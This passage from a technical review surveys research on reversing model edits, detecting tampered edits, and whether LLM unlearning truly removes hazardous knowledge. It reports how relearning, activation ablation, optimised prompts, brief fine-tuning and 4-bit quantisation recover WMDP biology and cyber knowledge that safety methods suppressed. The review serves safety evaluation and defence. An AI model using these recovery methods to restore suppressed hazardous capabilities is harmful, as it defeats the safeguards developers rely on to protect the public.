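Where the two papers overlap, these results agree with those of Ren and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction. Both papers tested AlphaEdit on ZsRE with freely written answers. Its reliability was 69.5% on Llama-3.1-8B in one and 64.5% on Llama 3 8B in the other, and both found that it largely preserved a Llama model's general abilities. Ren and colleagues did not test LocFT-BF. Their plain fine-tuning editor, FT-L, trains on only the last token of each answer. In Yang and colleagues' tests, FT-L scored close to zero regardless of training order.

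The papers also mean different things by "many edits". In Ren and colleagues' tests, an editor receives each fact once and applies it to the model left by the previous edits. LocFT-BF trains on all the facts together, going over each one several times. To add another fact later, the developer adds it to the list and trains on the whole list again. The 100,000 edits were therefore one training run on 100,000 facts, which doesn't show that a model can survive 100,000 separate operations.

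That may be a good way to work. At the 0.27 seconds per edit that Yang and colleagues measured for Llama 3, a run on 100,000 facts would take about seven and a half hours, so a developer could collect corrections and retrain every night. But the developer could no longer repair a single fact quickly.

A more important gap is that Yang and colleagues replaced the usual locality score with the benchmark average and did not test consequences. AlphaEdit did worst on those two scores in Ren and colleagues' tests, and nobody knows how LocFT-BF would do on them. LocFT-BF's results refute the claim that changing weights must ruin a model's general abilities, but they don't show that a model edited this way can reason from its new facts as well as one that reads them in its prompt.

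### Uncertainty after a single edit

Even one edit can do harm that the usual scores don't detect. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model edited to say that the basketball player Klay Thompson has changed teams. Before the edit, the model correctly answered that Thompson's teammate Stephen Curry had played only for the Golden State Warriors. Afterwards, it wrote that Curry won the 2019 championship with the Toronto Raptors. The edit still got a perfect locality score. Such scores often compare only the first token of an answer, and both answers began with "The Golden State Warriors".

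Gu and colleagues look for this kind of harm by asking each question in several wordings and sampling several answers to each. Their uncertainty score U averages two things: how much the answers to one wording vary, and how much the answers differ between wordings. The effect of an edit is

ΔU = (U_after − U_before) / U_before

Uncertainty rose by between 12% and 87% for every combination of model, editor and dataset tested. On Llama 3 8B, it rose by 24% to 58% with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

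People also graded answers to 20 edited questions and to related ones, on a scale from 0 to 5. AlphaEdit scored above 96% for both reliability and locality, yet its average grade on one set of related questions fell from 3.60 to 2.90. The grades are good evidence that the standard scores are too generous. They are weaker evidence that ΔU measures harm, because ROME had the largest rise in uncertainty while MEMIT had the largest fall in grades.

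Uncertainty can rise even when an edit leaves the weights unchanged, so a rise doesn't show that the weights were damaged. IKE, one of the methods tested, only adds the new fact to the prompt, yet it raised uncertainty by 40% on ZsRE, compared with 31% for AlphaEdit. Some of the rise probably comes from the conflict between the new fact and what the model learned in training.

In a separate experiment, the researchers added a penalty to ROME for disturbing the model's knowledge of five unrelated entities. The stronger the penalty, the longer each edit took. Beyond a certain strength, ROME failed to finish within 1,000 steps, although about 25 are normally enough.

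### Restoring saved weights and removing modules

Damage matters less if a developer can undo the edit. The surest way is to reload a saved copy of the original weights, but this also discards every later edit.

A developer can also save each change separately. A ROME update is the product of two vectors, so it takes very little space to store, and subtracting it from the weights removes it apart from rounding errors. But the editor calculated any later edits for a model that still contained the first one, so removing it may make them work less well. With a method like LocFT-BF, the developer can instead delete the fact from the list and train the original model again.

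Edits stored outside the original weights are easier to remove. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) gives each edit its own small module, which switches on when a prompt matches a stored key, much as in GRACE. Deleting the key disables the edit. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this on only five edits. After they deleted four of the keys, the model went back to its original wrong answers, such as placing the star Nu Cancri in Hydra instead of Cancer, and the fifth edit still worked.

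Only five examples support this claim, but it follows mostly from the method's design. The original weights never change, so the model must behave as before when the module is off. Luo and colleagues call this the first reversible editing method, which seems overstated, since deleting an entry from GRACE's memory has the same effect.

### Reversing one edit with another

Suppose the developer has changed the weights directly and kept no copy. The obvious remedy is a second edit that puts the old fact back. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, tested how well this works. Let E be the edit, R the operation meant to undo it, and θ₀ the original weights:

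θ₁ = E(θ₀), θ₂ = R(θ₁)

They call a model M behaviourally reversible if

d(M_θ₂) ≈ d(M_θ₀) for every measure d in a chosen set

Undoing an edit means restoring the model's original behaviour, even if the weights don't return to their original values. Reversibility is a matter of degree, and the behaviours to check are the model's responses on the edited fact, rewordings of it and neighbouring facts, along with its general stability.

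Caddeo and colleagues took 1,000 cases from CounterFact and started each run from a fresh model. In one case, the first edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, and a second edit with the same editor changed it back. They scored each fact by comparing the probabilities of the two answers. They measured stability as perplexity on 1,000 unrelated sentences, divided by the original model's perplexity.

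| Editor and model | Prefers the original answer after reversal | Same, reworded prompts | Neighbouring facts, after edit → after reversal | Median perplexity after reversal | Worst perplexity after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.9% | 96.1% | 75.6% → 78.4% | 1.0001 | 3,834 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 99.9% | 97.9% | 79.0% → 83.9% | 1.0004 | 1,229,461 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 98.9% | 96.2% | 77.0% → 78.4% | 1.0002 | 1.001 |
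| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.7% | 98.3% | 81.3% → 83.5% | 1.0003 | 1.005 |
| FT-L, GPT-J | 100% | 99.5% | 10.2% → 99.3% | 1.079 | 2.53 |

(The FT-L results cover 859 cases, because the others ran out of memory before the first edit.)

The second edit nearly always brought back the old answer, but it didn't fully restore the old behaviour. Apart from perplexity, the published results compare the reversed model only with the edited one, but Meng and colleagues' earlier figures provide a partial baseline for the original. On a larger set of CounterFact cases, the unedited GPT-2 XL gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one only about 78% of the time. After reversal the figure was 99.9%, so the second edit overshot, leaving the true answer more strongly favoured than it was originally. Scores on neighbouring facts came much closer to their starting point, at 78.4% after reversal compared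 with the 78.1% that Meng and colleagues measured before editing.

FT-L's jump from 10.2% to 99.3% is probably another overshoot rather than a true recovery. CounterFact's neighbouring questions tend to have the same correct answer as the original fact. For Darrieux, they are about other native speakers of French. The first edit seems to have pushed GPT-J towards answering "English" for almost everyone, and the second towards "French". After reversals with ROME and MEMIT, the same model scored only about 84%. FT-L's second edit also did further damage, increasing the median rise in perplexity from 2.1% to 7.9%.

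ROME made both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J collapse in the same 4 of the 1,000 cases, while MEMIT caused no collapses. The four edited facts were Chicago's twin city, Moscow's twin city, and the locations of places called Arthur and Bay. Reversing the edits didn't repair the models. For Arthur, the reversal raised average perplexity from about 28,000 to 18 million.

Caddeo and colleagues suspect that these facts are risky because places have so many connections to other places. The risk may also arise because all four prompts begin with a one-word name. ROME calculates a key by putting random text before the name, but a model may represent a word quite differently when it comes first in a text.

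Whatever their cause, these cases may help explain the disabling edits that Gupta and colleagues found with the same models and dataset. If each ROME edit has a 0.4% chance of wrecking the model, it would take 250 edits on average to reach one that does. Gupta and colleagues' models collapsed within a similar range, after 100 to 1,000 edits. A long series of edits might therefore be dangerous partly because it gives a rare bad edit more chances to occur.

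Caddeo and colleagues conclude that a second edit reliably restores the target fact but does not fully undo the first edit, and that the result depends on the editor, the model and the fact. The study's scope is narrow because GPT-2 XL and GPT-J date from 2019 and 2021, and each went through only one cycle of editing and reversal. Perplexity is also a coarse measure that could miss the kind of mistake the edited model made about Stephen Curry.

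### Reversing an unknown edit

A second edit can undo the first only if the developer knows what the first one changed. Someone who downloads a tampered model may not know which fact was edited or have the original weights. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* that the edited matrix often contains enough information to undo the change.

A singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest. An edit has to be strong to override what the model learned in training, so Youssef and colleagues guessed that it would appear among the strongest pieces. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest piece pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's update. In Llama 3, the update was spread over several pieces. To undo an edit, their method deletes the strongest few pieces.

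They tested it on 310 ROME edits, each made to a fresh model. The table shows what happened after they deleted the 15 strongest pieces. The last column gives the KL divergence from the original model's output distribution, before and after the deletion.

| Model | Original next token returns | Edited answer remains | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 93.9% | 1.0% | 6.04 → 0.01 |
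| GPT-J | 78.7% | 2.3% | 11.57 → 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 6.5% | 10.07 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6% | 24.5% | 8.99 → 1.53 |

The method was better at removing the edit than at recovering the original answer, and it did worst on Qwen2.5, the newest of the four models. Some of the misses were small, such as "footballer" instead of "soccer player". On six standard language tasks, the repaired Llama 3 did about as well as the edited one, but the comparison did not include the original model.

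Youssef and colleagues also trained one layer of a model to predict the answer an edit had inserted, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle, from the edited matrix. Its predictions were right 88% to 99% of the time, depending on the model and the version of ROME. The old answer often comes back when the strongest pieces are removed, which suggests that ROME mostly covers up the original fact without erasing it.

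## Does unlearning remove knowledge or only hide it?

Hiding an old fact is usually enough for a correction, because the developer only needs the model to give the new answer. It is not enough for hazardous knowledge in a model whose weights other people can obtain, since they may be able to recover it. Many unlearning methods reduce a model's score on a forbidden subject to the level of guessing, but a model can score that badly and still hold most of the answers.

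### Three unlearning objectives

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write the main unlearning losses in a common notation, in which π_θ(x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to a text x. Ordinary training raises this probability. Gradient ascent lowers it for the forget set by minimising

L_GA = average over the forget set of log π_θ(x)

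The logarithm has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering it until the model no longer writes properly. Developers therefore usually add the ordinary training loss on the retain set, a method called gradient difference.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) has a built-in brake. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, π_ref:

L_NPO = −(2/β) · average of log σ( −β log( π_θ(x) / π_ref(x) ) )

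Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Differentiating this loss gives gradient ascent's step for each text, multiplied by

w = 2 π_θ(x)^β / ( π_θ(x)^β + π_ref(x)^β )

The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With β = 1, a text whose probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value has a multiplier of 0.18, so it has little effect on further training.

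RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes hidden states instead of output probabilities. It picks a random direction u and trains the model to produce a multiple of u whenever it reads hazardous text:

L_RMU = average over forget-set tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

where h(t) is the hidden state for token t at a chosen layer and c sets the length of the target. A second term keeps hidden states for the retain set close to their original values. After training, the later layers receive something like noise when the subject comes up.

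All three losses depend only on what the model computes on the forget set, so none of them directly penalises storing the knowledge in the weights.

### Not saying, not revealing and not knowing

An unlearned model may fail to give an answer when asked directly, it may resist every attempt to prompt the answer out of it, or its weights may no longer contain the answer. Resistance to prompts may be enough for a hosted model, but an open-weight model needs the answer removed from its weights.

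Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal precisely. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

I( U(θ), Y ) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had instead dated from 1949, and the training data had said so, the weights after unlearning should look no different.

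Unlearning seems to hide knowledge before it removes it. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes an experiment that moved a model's weights in a straight line from their original values to their unlearned ones. The model first stopped reproducing the exact wording of the forgotten text, and lost the underlying knowledge only further along the line. A developer who stops unlearning once the model no longer reproduces the text may therefore stop before the knowledge is gone.

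### Training on some facts and testing on others

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on the forgotten material usually brings the answers back, but this doesn't show that the knowledge was still in the weights, because the fine-tuning might have taught the answers again. Deeb and Roger's test rules this out by using facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. They unlearn all of the facts, fine-tune the model on four fifths of them (T), and test it on the remaining fifth (V). The facts in T don't help the model infer those in V, so any knowledge of V that reappears must have been in the weights already, and training on T only undid whatever was blocking it.

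They measure the result as

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same training

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They used plain text to unlearn the facts and multiple-choice questions to test for them. They let each method lower the model's accuracy by at most 5% on material it should keep. For knowledge from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

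The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge an attack recovers, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 70%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score, so the attack would still have recovered most of the knowledge.

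Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, training on T restored much of the model's original knowledge of V.

The exception was a set of invented birthdays, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate for these was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, though it was still high after RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after training on T, so little or nothing seems to have survived the first two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores knowledge more superficially than pre-training does. If so, benchmarks that test unlearning on invented facts added by fine-tuning make it look more robust than it is.

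A high recovery rate shows that the knowledge was still in the model. A low rate doesn't show that it was removed, because a model might block each fact separately, in which case unblocking T would do nothing for V. To check, the researchers built a model that hid some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and training on T raised it to 83%. The test also requires independent facts, so it doesn't suit a skill such as programming, which can't be divided into them.

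### How little it takes

Most later tests use WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared RMU and NPO with ordinary refusal training on the model Zephyr-7B. The original model answered 64.4% of the biology questions correctly. The table shows its accuracy afterwards, in per cent.

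| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Prompts optimised to defeat the protection | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Protective directions removed from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

The ten examples came from material that the model was supposed to keep, so they could hardly have taught it the answers to hundreds of questions about dangerous pathogens. Removing directions from the activations doesn't change the weights, yet it fully restored the RMU model's score. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, much as refusal training does. NPO held up somewhat better than RMU, but it lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it by only one point.

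In a larger comparison, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, unlearned with eight methods, against five kinds of attack that change the prompt and six that change the weights or activations. The table shows results for four of the methods on WMDP's biology questions. The last column is a score for long written answers, which falls when a model stops writing fluently.

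| Method | Plain questions | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Written answers (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM (erasure of language memory) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR (tamper attack resistance) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting shows why removal of knowledge and resistance to prompts need separate tests. The best prompt attack raised the model's score by only two points, while the best tampering attack restored it almost fully. TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, was the only one of the eight methods to stay below 50%, but the resulting model could barely write.

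Che and colleagues undid leading unlearning methods with 16 steps of fine-tuning. Some of their attacks trained on biology papers from WMDP's forget set, so part of the recovery could be new learning. That part is probably small, because the training was so short and Łucki and colleagues' unrelated examples also worked well.

### Changes in the directions that texts share

Research since then has looked for the reason why recovery is so easy. As Ren and colleagues did for hidden states, Xiao and colleagues split a model's internal representations of the forget set into principal directions, or components, ranked from dominant to minor. For each component vₖ, they measured how much of the unlearning a relearning attack reversed:

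recovery ratio = ⟨h_u − h_r, vₖ⟩ / ⟨h_u − h_o, vₖ⟩

where h_o, h_u and h_r are the representations in the original, unlearned and relearned models. A value of 1 means full reversal. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. The minor components changed less but kept more of the change.

They also derive an approximate formula for this from a simplified model of training:

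recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

where σₖ² is the component's variance, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose an attack is long enough to make c σₖ² T equal to 3 for a dominant component. It reverses 95% of the change there, but only 3% in a component with a hundredth of the variance. Taken literally, the formula implies that an attacker who trained 100 times as long would get that change back as well. Xiao and colleagues argue that this wouldn't happen, because the attacker's gradients along minor components mostly cancel out across examples.

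Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, reached a similar diagnosis independently of that formula. In Llama 3.1 8B, the dominant components of text about hazardous biology corresponded to words such as "virus", "RNA" and "the", while minor ones responded to specific laboratory topics. Among the components they analysed, the top 50 received 34% of the weight changes from a fine-tuning attack and 33% to 41% of those from the older unlearning methods. Unlearning and relearning were therefore moving the weights back and forth along the same directions, which the model also uses for ordinary text.

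Their remedy, RepSelect, dampens the dominant directions in each gradient before applying it, which leaves only about 6% of the change in the top 50 directions. They tested it on three models and five datasets, holding every method to the same small limit on changes in the models' behavior on ordinary text. After relearning, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the forgotten answers was 4 to 40 times that of the best of five older methods. On Llama, ten passes of fine-tuning raised the average token probability in the hazardous biology answers from 1.7% to only 3.3%. MMLU scores stayed within 1% to 2% of the original.

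The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage, since NPO and RMU had barely begun to unlearn the biology when they reached the limit. RepSelect was also much less effective on bad habits than on facts. For answers that encourage cruelty to animals, the probability per token after relearning was only about 13% below the original. Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds, so a particular 50-token answer would be about a thousand times less likely. But a model can word a cruel answer in many ways, so making one wording rare doesn't make cruel answers rare overall.

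Xiao and colleagues' remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components before computing the loss. They used Deeb and Roger's test, again with Llama 3.1 8B. Each entry gives percentage accuracy before and after relearning. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
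| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

MLP Breaking trains the model's MLP outputs away from their original directions, and CIR is an earlier filter that removes dominant components from the gradients. The last row shows a large improvement over the 2024 results, because accuracy after relearning is close to guessing and MMLU fell by less than two points. Much of the improvement comes from CIR, though. MCU alone did little to improve RMU, except on the years of events.

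These results are hard to reconcile with Ren and colleagues' hypothesis that edits do harm by shifting hidden states along weak directions. RepSelect and MCU deliberately concentrate their changes in weaker directions and do less harm than other methods. The different text used to define the directions in the two lines of work may explain some of the conflict, but changes in weak directions evidently don't have to be destructive.

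Other 2026 results are more mixed. *BLADE* (2026) had by far the best score of eight methods on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, but one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set still weakened its unlearning. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) added a technique called update-matched unlearning to RMU in Llama 3.2 3B. The technique reduced recovery of the unlearned knowledge after both harmful and harmless fine-tuning, and the model also became better at learning an unrelated task. The improvement on the unrelated task matters because a method could pass relearning tests simply by making a model hard to train.

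### Sentence patterns

Harmless data can also undo unlearning. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that this depends more on the form of the sentences than on a related topic, which researchers had first assumed was the cause. They taught Llama 2 7B about TOFU's 200 authors, had it unlearn ten of them, and then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets of questions. The first set covered the same ten authors but never asked for their names. The second asked for other authors' names in the usual wording ("What is the full name of the author born in...?"). When the unlearning had used 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set recovered none of the forgotten names, while the second quickly brought them back.

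The likely reason is that unlearning had suppressed the wrong words. A typical answer begins "The full name of the fictitious author born in..." and ends with the name. Yoon and colleagues found that gradient ascent made this repeated opening much less likely but affected the name less. Training on any data with the same opening makes the opening likely again, and the model then completes it with the name.

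To fix this, they have GPT-4o reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that the texts have only the names in common. With gradient ascent, the names then stayed forgotten under the same attack. The model also retained more of the knowledge it was meant to keep, and its average score on the retain set was 0.31 instead of 0.16. Rewording takes little effort, so developers have little reason to skip it. But the main experiment uses TOFU, one of the benchmarks in which a model learns the facts through fine-tuning, so it is weaker evidence about knowledge from pre-training.

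This explanation doesn't weaken Deeb and Roger's result. The shared format of their T and V questions may be part of why the attack works so well, but the model can't get the year of an event from the format.

### What 4-bit compression undoes

Developers often compress a model before deploying it by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels, a process called 4-bit quantisation. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites earlier work in which this step alone recovered up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge. The paper attributes this to how little unlearning changes each weight. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest gap between neighbouring levels is about 0.00084 for a typical MLP weight. An unlearning method that spreads its effect over all eight billion weights, while protecting the retain set, can move each one by only about 0.000002, so most weights round to the same level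 as they did before unlearning.

Their method, MANSU, makes fewer but larger changes. It traces which MLP blocks contribute most to the forbidden answers and changes only about 3% of the weights, avoiding those that matter most for the retain set. It then enlarges any change too small to survive rounding. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and on MMLU.

| Method | Before compression | After compression | MMLU |
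|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | not reported | 60.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| NPO | 44.3 | 42.3 | 56.3 |
| MANSU | 43.0 | 39.0 | 57.3 |

If rounding simply erased the changes, gradient ascent's score should have returned to about 76%, but it rose by only five points. Rounding erases less than the comparison of sizes suggests. When weights change by a hundredth of the gap between levels, most still round to the same level, but about one in a hundred rounds to the next and so moves by a whole gap. The average change therefore survives, with added noise. Compression can clearly undo some unlearning, but the small size of the changes doesn't by itself explain how much.

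MANSU's fall from 43% to 39% may also have happened because compression tends to make any model slightly worse. Without a figure for the original model after compression, we can't tell whether compression deepened the forgetting. The forgetting was also only partial, and accuracy on related questions that the model should still have been able to answer fell from 76.3% to 52.3%. NPO did almost as well on this model.

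The choice of weights seemed to matter. When Sadhu and colleagues used random blocks instead of the traced ones, the model forgot less (50.0%) and its MMLU score fell to 47.0%. This gives some support to locating knowledge before changing it, although Hase and colleagues found that doing so was of little use for editing single facts.

### Training for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) tries to make unlearning survive any small change to the weights. In each step, it looks for the nearby change that would bring back the most knowledge, and trains against that:

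minimise over θ: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + ε) + λ · L_retain(θ)

where L_forget is an unlearning loss such as NPO's, ρ limits the size of the change and λ weights the retain set. Each step needs an extra gradient calculation, which roughly doubles the cost of unlearning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes NPO with SAM as matching the robustness of TAR, which relies on much more expensive training.

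In later comparisons, Xiao and colleagues found that SAM's benefits were inconsistent and that it often reduced the model's other abilities. SAM protects against weight changes only up to a chosen size, so an attacker with the weights can keep training beyond that size.

### Distilling into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether a model whose behaviour shows perfect unlearning has also lost the underlying knowledge. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much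 faster than the English-only model did.

They also trained a third network, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Both networks copied the same behaviour, so the hidden knowledge of Korean must have come from the bilingual model's old weights. An objective based only on outputs does not push training to remove that knowledge.

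One possible remedy is distillation, which trains one network to copy another's outputs. Developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues applied an ordinary unlearning method and then distilled the result into a randomly initialised network. The new network kept the wanted abilities and was much harder to retrain on the unlearned ones, which were Korean in one experiment and multiplication and division in another.

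A fresh network is expensive to train, so they also tried damaging the old one only partly. Their method, UNDO, mixes the unlearned weights with random noise N before distillation:

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

With α = 0, nothing changes. With α and β both 1, the network starts afresh. More damage takes longer to repair but removes more of what was hidden. They measure the benefit as

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

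where each P is a model's performance on the forgotten task after relearning, and "filtered" means a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. A score of 0 is no better than unlearning alone, and 1 is as good as never having learned. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with the computing power spent. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model with 60% to 80% of the computing power needed to retrain. SAM and another robust method, RepNoise, did much worse after 500 steps of relearning.

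UNDO saves 20% to 40% of the compute of a pre-training run, which is modest for a repair. It saves more on labelling, because it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it. If a developer already plans to distil a model, unlearning first adds very little compute.

The evidence is weaker for realistic models. With Gemma 2 2B and WMDP, UNDO made relearning slower but lowered the MMLU score by nearly 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on 0.015% as much text as the original training used. That may be right, but nobody has yet shown the full effect on a large model.

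### Comparison with a model that never learned

Any capable model can learn a subject from enough data, so an unlearned model eventually relearning it doesn't mean that unlearning failed. The fair comparison is with a model that never learned the subject and receives the same training.

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) describes small image classifiers that unlearned the handwritten digit 3 and then relearned it. After relearning, classifiers that had undergone one of four common unlearning methods reached 97% to 99% accuracy. Classifiers that had never seen a 3 reached 94% to 96% after the same training, so nearly all of the apparent recovery was ordinary learning.

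The researchers also tested the same classifiers by fitting a simple linear map from each one's internal features to those of the original, then checking how well the result recognised 3s. Unlearned classifiers scored 84% to 97%, while those that had never seen the digit averaged 59%. The relearning test had not shown this difference because it was too easy.

Language models show a similar gap. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that, on TOFU, its new method resisted relearning better than gradient ascent or NPO, but not as well as a model retrained without the forget set. Slow relearning can also be misleading, because a method may make fine-tuning harder without removing the knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested a model protected by RepNoise and recovered its knowledge by trying a wider range of training settings.

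A test of unlearning also depends on what was left out of the comparison model's training data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates removing the influence of particular examples from removing a whole behaviour. A model retrained without a hundred papers on a pathogen might learn the same things from a thousand others. That model would be a good enough comparison for someone who wanted their own data removed, but a developer worried about weapons needs one that never learned the subject from any source.

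Even then, an unlearned model may not resemble the comparison model retrained without the data. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) proves that leaving out even a tiny part of the data can cause a retrained model to learn features that the original never had, and suppressing what is already in the original can't produce those features. For safety this may be acceptable, provided the hazardous knowledge is gone and the rest of the model still works.

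The comparison should also cover nearby subjects, since a model trained without weapons material could still have learned ordinary biology. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured how much worse RMU made Llama 3.1 8B at predicting three kinds of text. Perplexity rose about 10,000-fold on the hazardous material and about 100-fold on harmless text from the same fields. It didn't change on Wikipedia, so a developer who checked only Wikipedia would have missed the damage on harmless text.

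Comparing an unlearned frontier model with one never trained on the target material would mean paying for a second pre-training run. Deeb and Roger's test avoids this for independent facts, because training on the facts in T can't teach the model those in V. For skills, developers may have to rely on small models like Lee and colleagues', unless they have already trained a version of the frontier model on filtered data.

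## Can behaviours and values be edited as facts can?

Behaviours such as GPT-4o's flattery and the later goblin habit don't fit the subject-relation-object format that fact editors need. To edit them, a developer has to specify the behaviour with either many examples or a direction in the model's hidden states associated with it.

### Editing models to write safer code

Language models learn security flaws from the code they train on. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, tested whether editing could correct this. They created an edit from each of 710 pairs of flawed and corrected functions, covering nine types of flaw. After the edit, a model given up to 150 tokens of code leading up to the flaw should continue with the next 50 tokens of the corrected version.

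They made all 710 edits to each of six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One editor, UltraEdit, calculates a change to one layer from hidden states and gradients, without repeated training. Another, DINM, finds the neurons most involved in the unwanted output and adjusts them. A third, which adds a side memory, gave erratic results. The edited models then completed new pieces of code, and CodeQL, which scans code for known kinds of flaw, checked every completion that compiled. The table gives average percentages over the six models and three randomness settings.

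| Editor | Secure code, edited flaw types | Secure code, 17 other flaw types | Programming tasks solved at first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 55.0 | 43.3 |
| UltraEdit | 75.0 | 58.5 | 39.3 |
| DINM | 78.1 | 58.5 | 33.7 |

These gains are modest, well below the 15% to 25% in the paper's abstract. DINM, which improved security the most, also did the most harm to ordinary programming. The harm grew with the number of edits. On Llama 3.2 3B, DINM lowered the share of tasks solved from 26.7% to 23.1% after 50 edits and to 12.8% after all 710.

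UltraEdit's gain on the other flaw types is less encouraging than it looks, because all of it came from DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGen, the only two models whose programming ability UltraEdit clearly damaged. The security score hardly changed on the other four. CodeQL counts code as secure if it raises no warning, even if the code doesn't do its job, so the two damaged models may have scored higher because they wrote code with less to flag.

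To restore the lost ability, Sun and colleagues trained the UltraEdit models further on general programming examples, with a penalty for moving the edited weights away from their new values. On a benchmark that requires code to be both secure and correct, this method, SafeEdit, raised the average score of eight models from 44.3% before any editing to 50.3%. Some of that improvement probably comes from the extra programming training, since most of the models ended up better at programming than the originals. The further training that made the edit usable was ordinary fine-tuning, which updates every weight in the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, SafeEdit took about seven hours, compared with 95 seconds for UltraEdit alone.

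### Turning a steering direction into an edit

Researchers can also describe a behaviour by the model's internal activations. They average the activations over answers that show the behaviour, such as refusals, and subtract the average over answers that don't. The difference is called a steering vector. Adding it to the hidden states while the model runs makes refusals more likely, but it shifts the hidden state at every token, whether or not the request is harmful.

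*Steer2Edit*, by a different team (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), uses the vector to decide which weights to change. It treats each attention head and each MLP neuron as a separate component with output weights Wᵢ, and gives each a rank-one update, the same kind of change that ROME makes:

ΔWᵢ = λᵢ v̂ k̂ᵢᵀ

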